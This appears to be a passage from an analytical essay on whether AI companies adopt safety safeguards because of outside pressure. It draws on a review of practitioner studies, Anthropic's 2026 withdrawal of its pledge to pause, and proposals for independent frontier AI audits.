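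Across these studies, people said their managers might support the work if it took less effort, if it promised long-term profit or protected the company's reputation, if customers or users wanted it, or if the company had to comply with a law or expected to have to. Deng and colleagues found that expected regulation often led companies to write internal policies, create jobs and set money aside before anyone could enforce it.

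That supports the view that the threat of a law can produce safeguards. But these are arguments that employees use on their managers, and an employee who cites regulation usually wants the safeguard already. She might truthfully say that the company always wanted to do it, even if her manager truthfully says they did it because a law was coming. To find out whether the company would have done it anyway, someone would have to ask whether she could have persuaded her manager without the law. The review's account of motives doesn't mention anyone asking that, although researchers in one or more of the 161 studies may have.

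In the review, practitioners in Europe were consistently more aware of these issues than people elsewhere, and many traced their knowledge to EU rules, especially the data protection law GDPR. People in the US and the UK more often first learned about the subject from their company's policies or from public debate. This suggests that the law raised awareness, but countries differ in other ways too. Researchers who studied Germany, for example, pointed to its tradition of worker councils.

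The review also shows why a company can respond to pressure without changing much. In finance, healthcare and recruitment, where laws on privacy and discrimination already applied, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided the experts or support to carry it out. More than 120 of the 161 studies mentioned that companies gave this kind of work lower priority than building products. An insider who says that regulation produced a safeguard may therefore be describing a formal requirement that staff lacked the time or support to follow.

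Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so the review isn't wholly independent of the industry it describes, though its findings are hardly favorable to that industry. A bigger problem is that the review may not apply as well to frontier labs. Deng and colleagues call for studies of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind because the pace and stakes there may create different pressures. Most of the research they found also predates the widespread use of generative AI or doesn't address it.

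In 2023 a researcher named Vaast re-interviewed 26 practitioners who had given interviews in 2020, and they described a broad shift toward taking AI ethics seriously. The design is worth copying at a frontier lab because a researcher with two sets of interviews can compare what people say they used to think with what they actually said in the first.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if it couldn't meet its own safety requirements was a forecast of how the company would act. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026.

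Anthropic had foreseen the problem of competition. In a footnote to its original framework, it allowed that a model might later need less protection, for instance because the world had better defenses against biological attacks. But it ruled out using the danger of other companies' language models as a reason to reduce protection, because that could start a "race to the bottom".

Karnofsky quotes a passage from a 2023 explanation by ARC Evals (now METR), which promoted these frameworks, suggesting that a developer could continue in some scenarios if rivals' models posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Yet METR also said such a policy should ideally be "a strong and reliable signal" of whether a company would notice danger and react properly, so a reader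 in 2023 could reasonably have taken a company's promise as a prediction of what it would do.

Some Anthropic employees seem to have encouraged that reading. On 14 October 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger published a post called "RSPs are pauses done right", which is listed on the *Responsible Scaling Policies* index page of the discussion site LessWrong. The title shows how he presented the idea at the time, but not what he thought Anthropic would do if its rivals refused to stop.

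The commenter who criticized the jailbreak protection also claims that Anthropic employees said on more than a dozen occasions that the framework tied the company to the mast. According to the commenter, some also said that Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. This is one person's recollection, and the commenter describes most dealings with Anthropic on the subject as terrible. But the commenter found Karnofsky clear and consistent, and someone simply attacking the company would have had little reason to say so. Some of the exchanges were in writing, so others can check them.

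Anthropic repeated its public commitment in the revised framework of May 2025. By then Karnofsky had been arguing inside the company for about three months for the change that later removed it. An outsider who read the policy that spring would have learned about the company's official position but not about this internal argument. This does not show that Anthropic was insincere, because its leaders may not yet have agreed with him.

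### Different reasons for the same change

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, identifies two main justifications for the change. The first is that Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down while others didn't, leaving less responsible companies in front. The second is that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since admitting it would trigger very costly protections or a pause.

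Anthropic's announcement adds that governments had moved slowly, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the company's tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models, according to Futurism. Karnofsky says that the poor outlook for regulation was not new, and that for him the revision was mainly about fixing mistakes in the original design.

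These reasons can all be sincere, but they have different implications for what Anthropic would have done if its main rivals had made the same promise and seemed likely to keep it. The pledge would probably have survived if competition was the decisive reason, but Anthropic might have rewritten it anyway if the decisive reason was the design. Karnofsky thinks that slowing down to meet the highest security requirements would perhaps have been a good idea if the rest of the industry could have been relied on to do the same, but he doesn't say whether he would then have kept the pledge unchanged.

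The most useful document would be whatever Karnofsky wrote when he first proposed the change in February 2025, because he wasn't yet explaining it to the public. If the proposal is mostly about the distorting effects of the old rules, it strongly supports his account. If it is mostly about rivals, he may now remember the reasons differently. The best witness would be a colleague who opposed the change. There probably is one, since Karnofsky mentions a fair amount of discussion within the company about whether the new goals would have as much force as the old commitments.

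His most damaging admission, which concerns the second justification, is that he felt an enormous amount of pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, although he says he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments. The admission deserves some extra weight because it casts doubt on the company's past safety assessments, so to a regulator it looks like a statement against interest. But it was also one of his best arguments to readers who were angry about the lost pledge, which reduces its weight somewhat. The internal assessments, including drafts and reviewers' objections, would show whether the pressure ever changed a result.

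### Why the change is an imperfect test

Anthropic said that it would pause alone if necessary, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. There are several problems with treating the withdrawal as the answer to a question from 2023 and concluding that Anthropic would never have paused.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before the pledge had required a pause. Karnofsky says the company had not yet gone ahead with a high-risk system, and presents the change partly as a way to avoid abandoning the promise at the last moment. So we haven't seen Anthropic refuse to pause. Circumstances had also changed since 2023, when promoters of these frameworks could hope that a law would soon bind everyone. A company that would have paused for six months while waiting for such a law might sensibly refuse to pause indefinitely without one. Some of the people involved were different too, including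 the person who led the rewrite.

The pledge's withdrawal is still evidence against the claim that Anthropic, under the conditions of 2023, would have paused for lack of safeguards even if its rivals had carried on. Given how much had changed, a reader might put the chance of a withdrawal by early 2026 at 40% if the claim is true and 70% if it is false. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.57, which would lower a 50% credence in the claim to about 36%. Someone who thinks conditions changed very little would replace the 40% with a lower number and end up more skeptical.

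None of this is strong evidence of whether Anthropic would have written a framework in 2023 without outside pressure, since a company can be eager to publish a policy and reluctant to keep its most burdensome clause. The change is better evidence of how long a safeguard lasts when outside pressure weakens. According to Anthropic, political interest in safety had faded by 2026. The company dropped the unilateral pause, which Karnofsky says no law had come close to requiring, and kept a published framework, which SB 53 now requires. This looks like what one would expect if outside pressure was holding the safeguards in place.

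But in 2026 Anthropic also promised to start publishing reports on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals much more detailed than existing laws require. A company that did only what outsiders forced it to do would have no obvious reason to add these. They are less burdensome than a pause, however, and customers or employees may have wanted them. The new practices may also leave better evidence, because a future researcher could compare the risk reports with what staff later remember. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, Karnofsky says, it will have to record in a risk report how it thinks its models and protections compare with those of its competitors, and what it did to encourage regulation. The next version of Anthropic's framework, from April 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

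In February 2026, Karnofsky said he didn't believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety framework. Refuting him would require a company that stopped training for a substantial time because its framework required it, and records showing that its leaders would otherwise have continued. A pause of a few weeks after an accident wouldn't be enough, since the company might have done the same without a framework.

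### What an outside reviewer could check

Several of the documents that would settle these cases are confidential, so outsiders would need permission to read them. Anthropic's 2026 framework requires an outside review of its risk reports only in certain circumstances, which its models had not met when the framework was published. Karnofsky says the company didn't commit to more partly because it would be hard to answer a reviewer's unfair criticism without discussing sensitive details in public. He adds that reviewers without a conflict of interest are hard to find, since many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organizations and may donate to them.

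He also says that Anthropic wants to start regular reviews well before its policy requires them. If Anthropic commissions a review early, its policy did not force it to, though legislators, customers or rivals may have wanted the review. An interviewer who wants to know whether Anthropic would have done an early review anyway should ask who proposed it and when.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent auditors to interview a company's staff and see confidential material, including records of how it makes decisions. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit. Some of the authors work for organizations that assess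 AI companies or might do so, and stand to gain if audits become common.

These audits would check whether a company is as safe as it claims, not what it would have done in other circumstances. But an auditor who is already reading the records could, with little extra work, look up when and why a project began. To check Karnofsky's claim about jailbreaks, for example, the auditor could find out when Anthropic first assigned researchers to the filters, what reason was given in the request for staff, and whether anyone had proposed the same project before September 2023.
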